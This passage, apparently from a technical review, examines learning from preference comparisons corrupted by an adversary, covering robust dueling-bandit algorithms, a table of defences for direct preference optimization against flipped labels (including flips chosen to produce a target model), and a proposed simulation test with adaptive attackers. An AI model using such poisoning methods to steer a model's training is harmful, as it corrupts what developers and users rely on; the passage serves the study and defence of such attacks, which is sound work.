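This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, under which corruption of order √T can ruin a learner with clean regret of order √T, because Cheng and colleagues assume that values curve down away from the best option. A comparison at a distance s from the best option then adds regret of order s², but an adversary that wants to make a distant option look best has to hide a difference of order s. The learner can therefore make many nearby comparisons that add little regret but take a lot of corruption to falsify. The film service doesn't have this advantage, because its catalogue is fixed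 and its values are linear in the features.

Yang and colleagues measure the effect of a wrong limit directly, but on a fixed data set of 160,000 comparisons, so the adversary cannot react to the learner's choices. One version of their defence for direct preference optimization removes the k comparisons whose reversal would change the training most, where k is the supplied limit. A softer version keeps all comparisons but gives the most influential ones less weight. Both use a limit of 48,000 flips. The table shows the KL divergence between the trained model's choices and those of a model trained normally on honest labels. The divergence is zero if the choices are identical.

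| Labels | No defence | Removal | Lower weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 48,000 random flips | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 48,000 flips of the most influential pairs | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| 48,000 flips chosen to produce a target model | 0.289 | 0.335 | 0.320 |

Allowing for flips that never happened moved the model little compared with the damage that removal prevented in the third row. But in the last row both defences made the result worse, even though the limit was exactly right. Removal eliminated only 42% of the flipped comparisons, and the other comparisons it discarded were honest. Knowing the correct number of flips therefore doesn't help if the defence protects the wrong comparisons. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the figure for removal from 0.335 to 0.118, but most of this improvement came from the penalty, which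 gave 0.130 on its own.

### A test of the tolerance level

The film service wants to know how much it loses by running RCDB with a fixed tolerance level C̄ when it doesn't know C. This requires a simulation, because regret depends on true values that real viewers can't report. The service could fit the ten weights to past comparisons and treat the fitted model as the truth. The test would then work like this:

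1. Choose C̄ and keep it the same in every run.
2. Run RCDB without flips, and then with budgets C that range from well below C̄ to well above it.
3. Let the adversary see each pair and the true answer before it acts, and let it know the algorithm and C̄.
4. Repeat each run with the true C in place of C̄, using the same simulated viewers and the same random numbers.
5. Report the clean regret beside the regret under attack, with the number of flips the adversary actually made.

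For 100,000 rounds, the default C̄ is 316, and suitable budgets would be 0, 30, 100, 316, 1,000 and 3,160. When C is zero, the learner that knows C gives every answer full weight, so the difference between the two learners measures how much unneeded protection hurts performance. When C is above C̄, the difference measures the harm from setting C̄ too low.

The clean regret can also be used to choose the largest budget to test. The impossibility argument for the sigmoid implies that an adversary needs on average at most half as many flips as the learner's clean regret to hide the better of two options. If the clean regret is 5,000, the test should include budgets of at least 2,500 flips, and preferably more, since the adversary needs more flips than the average in some runs.

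The choice of attack matters as much as the budget. The four attacks by Di and colleagues begin as soon as they can, and none of them imitates honest disagreement. The test should also include the adversary from the impossibility proof, which waits until the best film appears and then flips just enough answers to make it look mediocre. Another useful attack would do nothing until the learner is confident. Low regret in these tests wouldn't rule out a more damaging attack that nobody has tried.

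The published experiments cover parts of this design:

| Paper | What the learner assumes | Actual corruption | Is there a clean run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | the true C | 20 to 200 flips | no |
| Oh | a total of 125 for flips and delay in the main tests | 10 to 25 flips, plus delays | no |
| Ni and Lai | the true C, or no flips | 0 to 80 flips | yes |
| Lyu and colleagues | the attacker's budget | budgets of 3,500 to 35,000 flips | only without the defence |
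| Cheng and colleagues | the true ρ, or a fixed step size | total distortion of order T^0.5 or more | no |
| Yang and colleagues | a limit that is correct or too high | 0 or 48,000 flips | yes |

None of these experiments tests RCDB with a positive C̄ while the true count rises from zero to well above C̄. Among the experiments on online learners, Ni and Lai's is the closest. They compare assuming a fixed count with using the true count on the same simulated runs, but the only fixed count they try is zero. Oh's published code for RCDP-UCB could be a starting point for the missing experiment, with D set to zero and C replaced by C̄.
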